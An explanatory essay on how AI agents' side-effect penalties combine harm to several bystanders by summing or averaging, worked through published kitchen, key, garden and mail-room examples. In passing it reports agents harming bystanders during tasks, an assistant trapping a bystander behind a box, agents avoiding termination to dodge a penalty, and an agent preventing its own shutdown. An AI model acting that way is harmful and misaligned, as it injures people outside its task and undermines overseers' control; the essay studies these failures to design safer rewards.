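# Summing or averaging harm to bystanders in an AI agent's side-effect penalty

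## What a considerate agent is and how harm to others enters its reward

A side-effect penalty is the part of an AI agent's reward that falls when the agent's actions leave other people worse off. Designers add it because an agent that learns from reward pursues whatever the reward measures, and the reward for a task like cooking a meal or moving a box usually measures only that task. If the agent can harm several people at once, the designer also has to combine the harms into a single number, most simply by adding or averaging them. Both methods give the same result for one person, but for a crowd the results can differ so much that one version of the agent takes care to avoid harm and the other doesn't.

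Most research on these penalties is in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* specifies an action for each state, or the probabilities of several actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more total reward.

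The *value function* gives the value of each state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes value from immediate reward because a state with little immediate reward may still have a high value if good states tend to follow it. Many methods also discount future rewards, so that a reward counts for less with each step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1.0 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86 now. A *terminal state* is one that the agent can never leave and in which it earns no further reward, such as the state a cooking robot reaches when the meal is ready and its work in the kitchen is over.

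### Why a task reward leaves bystanders out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The reward it maximises does not depend on the condition of the vase, so it will break the vase to save even a little time. Such damage is a *negative side effect*, which is harm that an agent causes during its task and that nobody asked for.

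A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can attach a penalty to breaking it. But the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything an agent might damage. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalizing change in general. But an agent that loses reward whenever the room differs from its initial state will also resist changes that other people make. They also pointed out that some changes are welcome: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They treat avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to the interests of others.

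*Bystanders* are the people or other agents who share the environment and may be affected by the agent's actions, but did not set its task. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help one simulated user on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, while a simulated bystander, who appeared nowhere in the assistant's objective, pursued its own goals on the same grid. They measured the bystander's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much difference someone's own actions make to what happens next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant lowered the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on its abilities and on how the training defined the user's interest. The 96% came from assistants that worked from a guess at the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three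 time steps. In another layout, the assistant left the bystander trapped behind a box in a corner because the user's goal was never there. These results show that an assistant can harm a bystander without being rewarded for it, though grids this small tell us little about how often that would happen in a hospital or an office.

Software agents can affect far more people with one mistake. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of an owner who misconfigures a price-monitoring agent. The agent then sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and degrades it for other users.

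### A reward with two terms

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent a second source of reward. Its example is a kitchen that university students share. One agent, the *acting agent*, learns how to behave there. The other agents have fixed policies, and the designer can neither reward nor control them. They start only after the acting agent has reached its terminal state. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) added a robot chef to the example. The robot should clean up after cooking, leave some milk if others might need it, and keep the kitchen safe for students with severe allergies.

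The acting agent's reward has two terms. The first is the *task reward*, which the agent collects as it works. The second arrives once, at the terminal state, and depends on how well the others can do from that state, as measured by their own value functions. The designer multiplies each term by a number that the Toronto authors call a *caring coefficient*. Setting the coefficients to 1 for the task and 0 for the others gives the ordinary task-only agent, while setting the task coefficient to 0 gives an agent that works only for the others. Only the ratio of the two coefficients affects which policy is best, so it is simplest to fix the first at 1 and keep the name "caring coefficient" for the second.

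The acting agent does not need to know who will come into the kitchen next. Instead, it uses a probability distribution over possible value functions. If the distribution is wrong, the agent may fail to accommodate the others or even harm them.

In the kitchen scenes used to test the design, every action reduces an agent's reward by 1. A task-only agent that makes a salad leaves the fridge open, the food spoils, and the next cook cannot finish. The considerate agent takes one extra step to close the door. In a scene with peanuts, it takes two extra steps to disinfect the kitchen because the next cook has an allergy. The same scene was used to test a method based on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, in which the second term depends on what the acting agent *itself* could still do afterwards. That agent, which has no allergy, took one step to clean and left a kitchen that the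 allergic cook could not use. In a scene with a salt shaker, the same method led a tall agent to put the salt on the top shelf, so the shorter cook after it needed an extra step. The considerate agent knew for certain what the next cook would need, so these scenes test whether the second term works when its contents are right, but not how a robot would learn what to put in it.

Because the second term is added at the end, an agent that expects a large deduction on finishing may do better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that their basic version avoids this problem if every step has a negative reward, there is no discounting, and some policy is sure to reach a terminal state from any state. If the agent never finishes, its total reward then falls without limit, which is worse than any finite deduction.

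The two-term reward can also reward the agent for helping. In a scene with cookies, the acting agent takes one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps. The paper also gives a variant closer to a pure penalty, which uses the value to others of either the starting state or the state the agent leaves behind, whichever is lower. The agent then gains nothing by making others better off, but still loses reward by making them worse off. This suggests defining harm as the value a bystander could expect before the agent acted minus the value they can expect afterwards, or zero if they are no worse off. The lower of the two values is the starting value minus this harm. Since the agent can't change the starting value, rewarding the lower value is equivalent to penalising the harm (ignoring discounting, and among policies that finish).

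### The sum, the average and a small case

Suppose the acting agent can choose between a harmful action and a careful one that harms nobody. Four symbols are enough to describe the choice:

- c is what the careful action costs the acting agent in task reward
- h_i is the harm that the harmful action does to bystander i
- n is the number of bystanders
- a is the caring coefficient

In *Be Considerate*, the preprint of the same work, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) gave an example with one bystander that puts numbers on c and h. The example also relaxes the assumption, which they admitted rarely fits the real world, that the others wait their turn. Two agents work side by side, and both need the only key to a factory. If the acting agent leaves with the key, it ends with a total of −24 and the other agent, unable to finish, with −123. If it returns the key on its way out, it ends with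 −25 and the other with −33. Returning the key therefore lowers the acting agent's total by 1 (c) and spares the other a loss of 90 (h), so any caring coefficient above 1/90 makes the agent return it. With a coefficient above 1, the agent lets the other use the key first, which only swaps their scores, leaving the acting agent with −33 and the other with −25.

Too much caring can make even the group worse off. In a version where the agents take turns, a high enough caring coefficient led the first agent to haul extra materials to the factory for its successor, although it lost more by doing so than the successor gained.

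There is also no agreed way to choose the coefficient. Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test in which the assistant maximised the user's and the bystander's empowerment together, with equal weights. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward dropped significantly. They called the choice of weights "non-trivial" and saw no ground truth about whom to put first.

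The trade-off between c and harm also appears in language models. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude monitors conversations between AI agents and can step in when one turns hostile, but doing so leaves other conversations unreviewed. Claude always stepped in when fewer than three conversations would go unreviewed, and did so less often as that number rose.

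With more than one bystander, the designer has to combine the harms. The *summed penalty* for the harmful action is

a(h_1 + ... + h_n)

and the *averaged penalty* is

a(h_1 + ... + h_n)/n

Under either rule the agent takes the careful action when the penalty for the harmful one is greater than c.

Suppose the robot chef has used the salt, and putting it back in its usual place would take five steps. If the robot leaves it where it is, each student who cooks later needs one extra step. Then c = 5 and each h_i = 1, and we set a = 1. With 3 students, the summed penalty is 3 and the averaged penalty is 1. Both are below 5, so the robot leaves the salt under either rule. With 100 students, the summed penalty is 100, so the robot puts the salt back under that rule. The averaged penalty is still 1, so under averaging the robot leaves the salt, which saves it 5 steps but adds 100 steps in total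 for the students.

A designer who prefers the average could raise a to 6, and the robot would put the salt back for 100 students. But it would also put the salt back for 3 students, or for one, even though it would give up more than they would lose in total. Summing has a drawback too, since a large enough crowd can outweigh any task even if each person loses almost nothing.

### Harms need a common scale

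Both formulas add h_1 to h_2, which makes sense only if a harm of 1 to one bystander is as bad as a harm of 1 to another. Dividing by n afterwards doesn't remove this requirement.

Different people's rewards are not guaranteed to be on the same scale. If a designer multiplies all of an agent's rewards by 1,000, the best policy stays the same, so the agent can behave as before while its losses look a thousand times larger. Watching what people do therefore won't reveal the scale of their rewards. If two students use the kitchen, one with rewards from 0 to 1 and the other with rewards from 0 to 1,000, an agent that minimises the sum or average of their losses will in practice serve the second student.

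The kitchen scenes hide the difficulty because every agent loses 1 per action, so steps serve as a common unit. For a different kind of harm, the 2024 Toronto paper simply chooses a number, and a neighbour named Alice loses 20 if someone walks on her flowers. That is reasonable for an illustration, but in a real garden someone would have to justify the 20.

Alamdari and colleagues listed as a limitation of their approach that different agents may gain rewards "at very different scales", which they called a classic philosophical problem. Giving each bystander a separate caring coefficient might correct for this, but they conceded that the right values may be hard to determine. Another option is to rescale everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, but then the worst that can happen to a student who only wants a snack counts as much as the worst that can happen to a student with a severe allergy.

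A shared unit of measurement doesn't settle this either. Everyone's empowerment is measured in bits, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a button that cuts power to a million homes gives its holder just one bit, the same as any other two-position switch.

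## Which published formulas sum and which average

*Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues, contains both kinds of penalty. One formula adds up what happens to each bystander. Three others multiply each bystander's value by a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the result is an average if every bystander is equally likely. The averaging is easy to miss because the number of bystanders doesn't appear in those three formulas.

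The table shows the five versions of the second reward term, with their equation numbers from the 2022 paper. V_i(end) is the value to bystander i of the state the acting agent leaves behind, V_i(start) is the value to them of the starting state, p_i is a probability and a is the caring coefficient. The last column assumes n equally likely bystanders, each with one value function. The table leaves out discounting.

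| Equation | Second term | Weight on each bystander |
|---|---|---|
| 2, expected return | a × (p_1 V_1(end) + ... + p_n V_n(end)) | a/n |
| 3, worst case | a × the lowest V_i(end) | a for the worst-off, 0 for the others |
| 4, losses only | as in Equation 2, but with the lower of V_i(end) and V_i(start) | a/n |
| 5, one coefficient each | a_1 V_1(end) + ... + a_n V_n(end) | a_i |
| 6, options | a × the total probability of the options that others can still carry out | a/n |

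### Averaging through probabilities

The expected-return formula multiplies the value from each possible value function by that function's probability and adds the results, which gives a weighted average. The designer decides whether the functions belong to different people, are guesses about the same person, or are a mix of the two. If there is one function for each of 100 students, and all are equally likely, each function has a probability of 1/100 and the formula gives the plain average over students.

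Whether this average understates the harm depends on how many people cook afterwards. In the salt example, each later cook needs one extra step. If only one of the 100 students will cook and the robot doesn't know which, the expected harm is one step, and the average is correct. If all 100 will cook, one after another, the expected harm is 100 steps, but the formula still gives 1.

A designer can also use the same formula to compute a sum. Alamdari and colleagues noted that a single value function on the list may combine the values of several people. If the list's only entry is the total for all 100 students, the average equals that total.

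The losses-only formula uses the same probabilities, so its weight is also a/n. It makes a separate comparison for each value function, so if each function belongs to one person, gains for five people can't make up for a loss to a sixth. Gains and losses can still cancel within one value function. In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues warned that the best policy under this formula might still cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it. If one value function represents a whole group, a benefit to one member can offset harm to another.

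The worst-case formula uses only the lowest value given by any value function with a probability above zero, however small. Adding a bystander changes the result only if they are worse off than everyone else. The preprint suggested this formula for avoiding rare disasters.

Alamdari and colleagues compared these three formulas in an experiment with a doll. Six agents, each with its own entry point on a small map, aim to play with the doll, put it somewhere for the next agent and leave the way they came in. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the caring coefficient is 10. A task-only agent leaves with the doll. With the expected-return formula, the acting agent puts the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents. With the worst-case formula, it puts the doll where the distance to the farthest agent is smallest. With the losses-only formula, it leaves the doll where it was, because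 moving it would make agent 6 worse off. With the method based on Krakovna's earlier work, it puts the doll at its own entry point for its own next visit.

Replacing the average in the expected-return formula with a sum would change how far the acting agent will walk to reach the spot that is best for the six agents as a group, but not which spot that is. With a coefficient of 10, an extra step is worthwhile under averaging if it saves the group more than 0.6 steps in total, and under summing if it saves more than 0.1. The two rules would therefore differ only on spots that require the acting agent to walk between about 1.7 and 10 extra steps for each step the group saves.

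The options formula depends on what others can still do. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a skill or task that an agent can start only from certain states, such as collecting a parcel when the key to the mail room is within reach. If all options are equally likely, the acting agent earns *a* times the share of options that others can still start.

In the experiment for this formula, five other agents, A to E, may later need the key to a mail room. The acting agent has collected its own parcel and can leave the key in one of three places. Room 1 is the closest, but only C and D can enter it. Everyone except E can enter Room 2. All five can reach the Common Area, which is far away. With a caring coefficient of 1, the agent leaves the key in Room 1, where 40% of the others can get it. With a coefficient of 5 it chooses Room 2, and with 25 it walks to the Common Area.

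### Adding with a coefficient for each person

Equation 5 separates uncertainty about what one person wants from the number of people, which the expected-return formula combines. For each person, the acting agent averages over that person's possible value functions and multiplies the result by that person's caring coefficient. It then adds up the results for everyone without dividing by the number of people, and Alamdari and colleagues described the total as an expected sum of returns. Their sum also includes the acting agent's own future, which matters if the agent will use the kitchen again.

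If the designer switches from Equation 2 to Equation 5 and keeps a as the coefficient for every bystander, each person's weight rises from a/n to a. The bystander term becomes n times as large, while the task reward stays the same.

The mail room has five other agents, so a sum with a coefficient of 1 is the same objective as an average with a coefficient of 5. With a coefficient of 1, an agent that left the key in Room 1 under averaging would take it to Room 2 under summing. With a coefficient of 5, switching to a sum would move the key from Room 2 to the Common Area. Alamdari and colleagues suggested thinking of the coefficient as a budget, the amount of reward the acting agent is willing to give up so that an option can be carried out. The five other agents share that budget under averaging, while each has a budget of that size under summing.

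The designer can undo the change by setting every coefficient in Equation 5 to a/n, so for a fixed group the two formulas differ only in their coefficients. If a sixth agent joins and the coefficients in Equation 5 stay fixed, that agent adds a term and the other five keep their weights. In Equation 2, the probabilities must still add up to 1, so the weight of each of the other five falls from a/5 to a/6.

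The garden experiment tested Equation 5, but with a fixed group of three agents. All of them want to walk from the same corner of a map to the exit, and they lose 1 for each step. Agent 2, called Alice in the 2024 paper, has her garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if someone walks through it. The acting agent, agent 1, gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1. It walks through the garden if its coefficient for agent 2 is 0 and takes the longer path if that coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, it loses 50 to build a fence, which also makes agent 3 take the longer path.

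The fence appears only in the last case because only there does agent 1 gain more from it than it loses. Going round spares agent 2 the damage from agent 1, but agent 3 may still walk through later. Suppose agent 3 would do so once. With a coefficient of 1, preventing this is a gain of 20 for agent 1, less than the 50 it loses on the fence. With a coefficient of 10, the gain is 200. The break-even coefficient is slightly above 2.5, because agent 3's extra steps also count against the fence. The three agents together are at least 30 worse off with the fence than if agent 1 had walked round. Adding up everyone's losses therefore doesn't maximise the group's total when the coefficients are unequal.

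No experiment in *Be Considerate* compares Equation 2 with Equation 5 on the same map or varies only the number of bystanders. The factor of n follows from the formulas alone. The formulas don't show how a learning agent would behave as the number of bystanders grew, because such an agent only approximates the best policy.

The preprint contains two more formulas with a coefficient for each person. One is for agents that act at the same time, as in the experiment with the shared factory key, and it adds up everyone's expected rewards at every step. The other uses only the worst-off agent's result, which Alamdari and colleagues found by multiplying each person's value by that person's coefficient and taking the lowest. This works as intended when values are negative, as they are when every step has a reward of -1, because a higher coefficient then lowers a person's result and makes it more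 likely to be the lowest. With positive values, a higher coefficient would make the acting agent less likely to consider that person.

In their 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues kept the probability-weighted formulas and the sum, and reused the garden experiment without running new ones. They added that the index i may stand for a subgroup instead of a person, and that a voting method could combine the members' value functions into one for the subgroup. The sum may then not reflect how many people are in each subgroup. Suppose a kitchen has 90 residents and 10 guests, and each subgroup has one value function on the scale of a single person's. If both subgroups get the same coefficient, the sum has two equally weighted terms, and a guest counts nine times as much as a resident.

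### Where the division came from

The probability-weighted form is older than *Be Considerate* and comes from methods that protect the acting agent's own abilities. These methods divide by the number of states or goals, or by a measure of total ability, and none counts people.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins with a flaw in a simpler penalty, which depended on how hard it would be to return to a *baseline* state, such as the starting state or the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Any irreversible action made a return impossible and brought the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. The penalty therefore gave an agent that had to do one irreversible thing no reason to avoid doing more.

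*Relative reachability* measures how much harder each possible state is to reach now than it would have been from the baseline, and counts zero if it is no harder. It then adds up these reductions in reachability and divides by the number of states, |S|. The result is an ordinary average, and more damage makes it larger because more states become unreachable.

This penalty does not grow in proportion to the number of broken vases. Suppose a room has several vases that nobody can mend, every combination of broken and intact vases is a possible state, and the penalty ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state. Each vase is intact in half of all states, so breaking one makes half of them unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. After a second vase it is 0.75, and after a hundred it is just under 1. The first vase adds 0.5 whether the room holds two vases or two hundred. If every vase belonged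 to a different neighbour, the penalty for harming a hundred neighbours would be less than twice the penalty for harming one.

Krakovna and colleagues also wrote down a general form for such penalties:

Σ w_x f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(now))

Here x runs over "sources of value", w_x is a weight, and f determines which changes count. For relative reachability, the sources are states, the weight is 1/|S|, and f ignores improvements. If the sources are instead n bystanders and f still ignores improvements, the summed and averaged penalties differ only in w_x, which is a for the sum and a/n for the average.

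*Attainable utility preservation* measures side effects using reward functions instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) gave an agent a set of additional reward functions, which could be randomly generated. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could do on each function after acting with how well it could do after waiting. The penalty is the plain sum of the absolute differences. Increases count as well as decreases, partly because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes more able to collect rewards.

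Turner and colleagues then divided this sum by the agent's total ability on all the additional functions if it waits, which they called SCALE. They also allowed dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead. Suppose there are 30 functions, the agent's ability on each is 2, and an action changes each ability by 0.5. The changes sum to 15, the total ability is 60, and the penalty before weighting is 0.25. With 60 functions, it would be 30 divided by 120, which is also 0.25. Dividing by SCALE therefore stops the penalty from growing with the number of functions, as dividing by the number of functions would.

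The sum is divided by total ability because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary, and the division removes any factor that all the functions share. But it doesn't put the functions on a common scale, so a function with very large values still dominates both the sum and the divisor.

The division also spared Turner and colleagues from choosing a new λ, the weight of the penalty, each time they changed the number of additional functions. They normally used 30 random functions but found that five were enough. In their experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing on any additional function. The sum of changes then equals SCALE, so the agent receives 1 − λ for reaching the goal, however many functions there are. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the goal.

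In comparing the two methods, Krakovna and colleagues wrote attainable utility as a simple average, dividing by the number of reward functions, |R|. In the example with 30 functions, this would give 0.5 instead of 0.25, so even two descriptions of the same method can need different weights.

The third method led directly to *Be Considerate*. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reasoned that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't later put flowers in it. They assumed that exactly one unknown task would follow, and that each possible goal state was equally likely to be its goal. The agent's second reward is therefore β times the average, over all goal states, of how well it could do on a future task with that goal. β serves as the caring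 coefficient.

Dividing makes sense here because only one task will follow, so the agent should weight each candidate by the probability that it comes next. Alamdari and colleagues wrote that this method inspired theirs, and proved that, without discounting, it is a special case of their expected-return formula. They kept the probabilities but let the value functions belong to different people. The reasoning for dividing still holds if only one of those people comes next, but not if all of them do. Alamdari and colleagues never argued that a person's loss should count for less because others share the kitchen.

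Krakovna and colleagues used the highest β that still let the agent complete its current task, which would also have hidden the difference between a sum and an average. Without the division by |S|, the second reward would have been |S| times larger and the highest workable β would have been |S| times smaller, so the agent would have behaved the same.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but adjusts the weight λ while the agent is running, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. If the number of bystanders n stays constant, this calibration should settle on a weight n times smaller for a sum than for an average, making the two penalties equal. A designer who sets the weight once and then sends the agent into kitchens with different numbers of bystanders doesn't get this correction.

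### Counting blocked goals

The choice is more explicit in symbolic planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal instead of learning from rewards. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) listed pairs of an agent and a goal it might later pursue, and gave each pair a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the pairs in which it leaves the agent unable to reach the goal, and lower is better. If every weight is 1, the score is the number of blocked pairs. If each weight is the probability that the next agent and its goal will be that pair, the score is the probability that the plan blocks the next agent from its goal. Klassen and colleagues described both uses, and a third in which the weights reflect how important it is to keep each goal reachable.

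In the main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals and scores 3. It can clean up to three squares on the way, and a plan that does so blocks only one of the beaver's goals and scores 1. If the goals were weighted by equal probabilities, the scores would be 1 and 1/3.

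The planner chooses the same plan whether or not the score is divided by a fixed number. It picks the lowest-scoring plan among those that get the truck to the factory, and it doesn't weigh that score against any cost to the truck, so the size of the score doesn't matter. The division in *Be Considerate* does matter, because its agent trades bystanders' losses against its own reward.

This method counts goals rather than victims. With weights of 1, blocking one of the beaver's two goals is as bad as blocking the raccoon's only goal. A designer who wanted each animal to count equally would have to give each of the beaver's goals a weight of one half.

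Klassen and colleagues tested planning methods on twelve problems with two to four agent–goal pairs. Ordinary planning blocked at least one goal in five of the problems. Plans chosen for the lowest score blocked a goal only in the truck problem, where they blocked one of three. Changing as little as possible in that problem reduced the number of unintended changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. Finding the lowest-scoring plan for the truck problem took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

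### Methods with a single bystander

Some methods have only one bystander, so summing and averaging over bystanders give the same result. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019), an agent estimates the value of another's situation by imagining that the two have swapped places and applying its own value function. It then maximises a weighted average of its own value and this estimate, with weight β (called "selfishness") on its own value and 1 − β on the estimate.

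In one experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. When they collide, their positions determine which one harms the other. The robot earns 1 for every step it survives, and a harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger. Selfish robots therefore harmed the cat more often and survived more easily. Less selfish ones learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. In a second experiment, the robot could take batteries that a human also wanted, and each further battery was worth less to whoever took it. The rewards were most equal at a β of 0.5, where the robot and the human count equally.

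The published algorithm considers only the closest other agent, so in a crowd it would neither sum nor average. Bussmann and colleagues suggested replacing that agent's estimate with the average over all the others, which they described as explicitly utilitarian. Utilitarians usually count everyone equally, but with n other agents this formula does so only if β, the robot's own weight, is 1/(n + 1). With nine others, β would have to be 0.1. If it stayed at 0.5, the robot would count as much as all nine together.

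The joint objective that Yang and colleagues tested gives equal weight to one user and one bystander, so it also leaves open whether to sum or average over several bystanders. If the grid had a second bystander, equal weights for all three would reduce the user's weight from a half to a third. Averaging over the bystanders would keep the user's weight at a half and give each bystander a quarter.

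## How the number of bystanders changes the trade-off between task and harm

The *break-even weight* is the caring coefficient at which the acting agent is indifferent between the harmful action and the careful one. A higher coefficient makes it choose the careful action.

Let H be the total harm, h_1 + ... + h_n. Under a summed penalty, the harmful action costs the agent aH and the careful action costs it c, so it is indifferent when aH = c. Under an averaged penalty it is indifferent when aH/n = c. The break-even weights are therefore

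- c/H for the sum
- nc/H for the average

The robot chef can save 5 steps by leaving the salt out, but each student then needs one extra step. With 3 students, the break-even weight is about 1.7 for the sum and 5 for the average. With 100 students, it falls to 0.05 for the sum but stays at 5 for the average.

For a fixed number of bystanders, n, summing and averaging rank harms to bystanders identically, but summing gives harm n times as much weight relative to the task. Once the designer adjusts the penalty coefficient to cancel this factor, no test with n bystanders can distinguish the two rules.

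A coefficient of 1 means different things under summing and averaging. A summing agent with a coefficient of 1 takes care whenever the task reward it loses by doing so is less than the total harm it prevents to bystanders. An averaging agent needs a coefficient of n, the number of bystanders, to do the same.

### Widespread and local harm

The effect of adding bystanders on the break-even weight depends on how the total harm changes with their number. *Widespread harm* falls on every bystander, so if each of n bystanders loses h, the total is nh. *Local harm* falls on a fixed number of people, k, however many others are present, so the total stays at kh.

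| Harm | Total | Break-even weight, sum | Break-even weight, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread | nh | c/(nh), falls as n grows | c/h, constant |
| Local | kh | c/(kh), constant | nc/(kh), rises as n grows |

The rise in the last cell comes from *dilution*, in which each additional person reduces the weight of everyone else's harm, even if that person has nothing to lose.

Suppose the robot saves one step by leaving the salt on the top shelf, and two short students then need one extra step each. If the penalty sums the harm, it equals the step saved when its weight is 1/2, however many tall students live there. If the penalty averages the harm, that break-even weight is 2 in a flat with 4 students and 20 in a hall with 40. With a weight of 3, an averaging robot would use the lower shelf in the flat and the top shelf in the hall, although the top shelf would give two students one extra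 step each in both places.

A summed penalty grows with the number of people harmed, not with the size of the population. The 36 extra students in the hall can all reach the top shelf, so they each add zero to the sum. Under a sum, harm to a crowd can outweigh the task only if the action harms many people in it.

Many real cases fall between the two rows of the table, and how to treat them depends on whether the total harm grows with the number of bystanders. If one student in twenty has an allergy, the number harmed grows in proportion to the crowd, so the break-even weights change as they do for widespread harm. If the robot uses up two litres of shared milk, everyone is affected, but the shortage is two litres whether 4 people share it or 40, so the formulas for local harm apply.

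The work needed to avoid harm can also grow with the number of bystanders. Suppose the robot has to wipe one chair for each of n students, wiping a chair takes one step, and a dirty chair does its user harm equivalent to three steps. The break-even coefficient is 1/3 under the sum, regardless of n, and n/3 under the average. With 30 students and a coefficient of 5, an averaging robot wipes no chairs, because dividing each chair's harm by 30 makes the penalty for leaving it dirty smaller than the one step needed to wipe it.

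### More people around the shared key

In the mail-room experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, an averaging agent with a coefficient of 1 left the key where 40% of the five other agents could get it. That share rose to 80% with a coefficient of 5 and 100% with a coefficient of 25. The figures below for larger groups are calculated from the published formula, not measured in experiments.

The three choices already reveal roughly how far apart the storage places are. Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 raises the share of agents with access by 0.4, which is worth 0.4 steps at a coefficient of 1 and 2 steps at a coefficient of 5. The agent stayed with Room 1 at the lower coefficient and chose Room 2 at the higher one, so Room 2 must cost it one or two extra steps. By the same reasoning, the Common Area costs between one and five steps more than Room 2. (This assumes that the agent learned the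 best policies and that there was no discounting.)

If we add 20 agents with the same pattern of access, 10 of the 25 can enter Room 1, 20 can enter Room 2 and all can reach the Common Area. The shares are still 40%, 80% and 100%, so an averaging agent makes the same choices as before. A summing agent with a coefficient of 1 now gets rewards of 10, 20 or 25 instead of 2, 4 or 5. An averaging agent would get the same rewards with a coefficient of 25, so the summing agent walks to the Common Area.

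Suppose instead that the 20 newcomers never need the key. Their value is the same wherever the key is, so they don't affect a summing agent's choice. Averaging, however, reduces the weight on each of the original five agents from a/5 to a/25.

| Other agents | Rule and coefficient | Equivalent coefficient in the original experiment | Where the key goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | average, 5 | 5 | Room 2 |
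| 5 | sum, 1 | 5 | Room 2 |
| 25, all need the key | average, 5 | 5 | Room 2 |
| 25, all need the key | sum, 1 | 25 | Common Area |
| 25, five need the key | average, 5 | 1 | Room 1 |
| 25, five need the key | sum, 1 | 5 | Room 2 |

In the fifth row, agents A and B lose access to the mail room because 20 people with no use for the key have arrived. The designer would have to raise the coefficient from 5 to 25 to get the key back to Room 2, and to as much as 125 to get it to the Common Area.

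As in the salt example, this makes sense if only one of the 25 will come, because the chance that the one who comes needs the key has dropped from certainty to one in five. But if all 25 will come, A and B will certainly be locked out.

### The factory key with more than two agents

In the shared factory key example from the 2021 preprint by Alamdari and colleagues, returning the key makes the acting agent worse off by 1 and the other agent better off by 90, so the break-even weight is 1/90.

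Most of that 90 comes from the 100 that the designers chose to deduct when an agent can't get into the factory and so fails at its task. Without this deduction, the agent's total would be −23 instead of −123, and it would do better than the −33 it gets when it completes the task. If the deduction had been 1,000, the break-even weight would have been 1/990. The break-even weight is therefore meaningful only to the extent that the numbers describing the harm are.

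The example extends by arithmetic to m other agents, assuming that the agent returning the key still loses 1 by doing so and that everyone who needs the key loses 90 without it. This ignores the need to queue for a single key. The table shows the break-even weights.

| Other agents (m) | All need the key, sum | All need the key, average | One needs the key, sum | One needs the key, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
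| 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.00011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.000011 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 11 |

With a coefficient of 1 and more than 90 other agents, an agent that averages harm would keep the key to save itself a single step, even though the one agent that needs it would lose 90.

With a coefficient above 1, the acting agent lets the other agent use the key first, so it loses 8 and the other gains 8. If it let m others go first, and each turn delayed it by 8 steps, it would lose 8m and they would gain 8m in total. The break-even coefficient would stay at 1 if the penalty summed the harm to the others and rise to m if it averaged the harm, as with the chairs.

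The number of agents also affects how finely a designer has to search for a coefficient. In a version where two agents take turns, Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent 700 times, raising its coefficient from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. If the sum covered 100 identical successors, the same range of behaviour would lie between 0 and 0.07, and steps of 0.01 would skip nearly all of it.

### When everyone faces the same choice

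When everyone in a group, rather than just one agent, has to decide whether to be considerate, each person is both an acting agent and a bystander to the others. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, defined a break-even weight for this situation. They added a multiple of the group's total payoff to every player's own payoff. The game's *selfishness level* is the smallest multiple at which an outcome that is best for the group is also a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no player can gain by switching alone.

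One of Apt and Schäfer's examples is a prisoner's dilemma with n players. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 and gives 2 to each of the other players. If everyone else cooperates and one player stops, that player gains 1 while the others lose 2(n − 1) between them. The group's total payoff therefore falls by 2(n − 1) − 1 = 2n − 3, so the player must give the total a weight of at least 1/(2n − 3) for stopping to bring no net gain. This agrees with their general formula, c/(b(n − 1) − c), where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to each other player. If each player instead cares about the group's mean payoff, the weight has to be n times larger, n/(2n − 3).

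In Apt and Schäfer's public goods game, each player can pay into a fund, and an organiser multiplies the money by a fixed number r and divides it equally among all n players, including those who paid nothing. A player who holds back one unit saves that unit but loses r/n, for a net gain of 1 − r/n, while the group as a whole loses r − 1. The weight needed on the total to offset the player's gain is (1 − r/n)/(r − 1), which matches their formula. For r = 2 this is 1 − 2/n, and the weight on the mean is n − 2.

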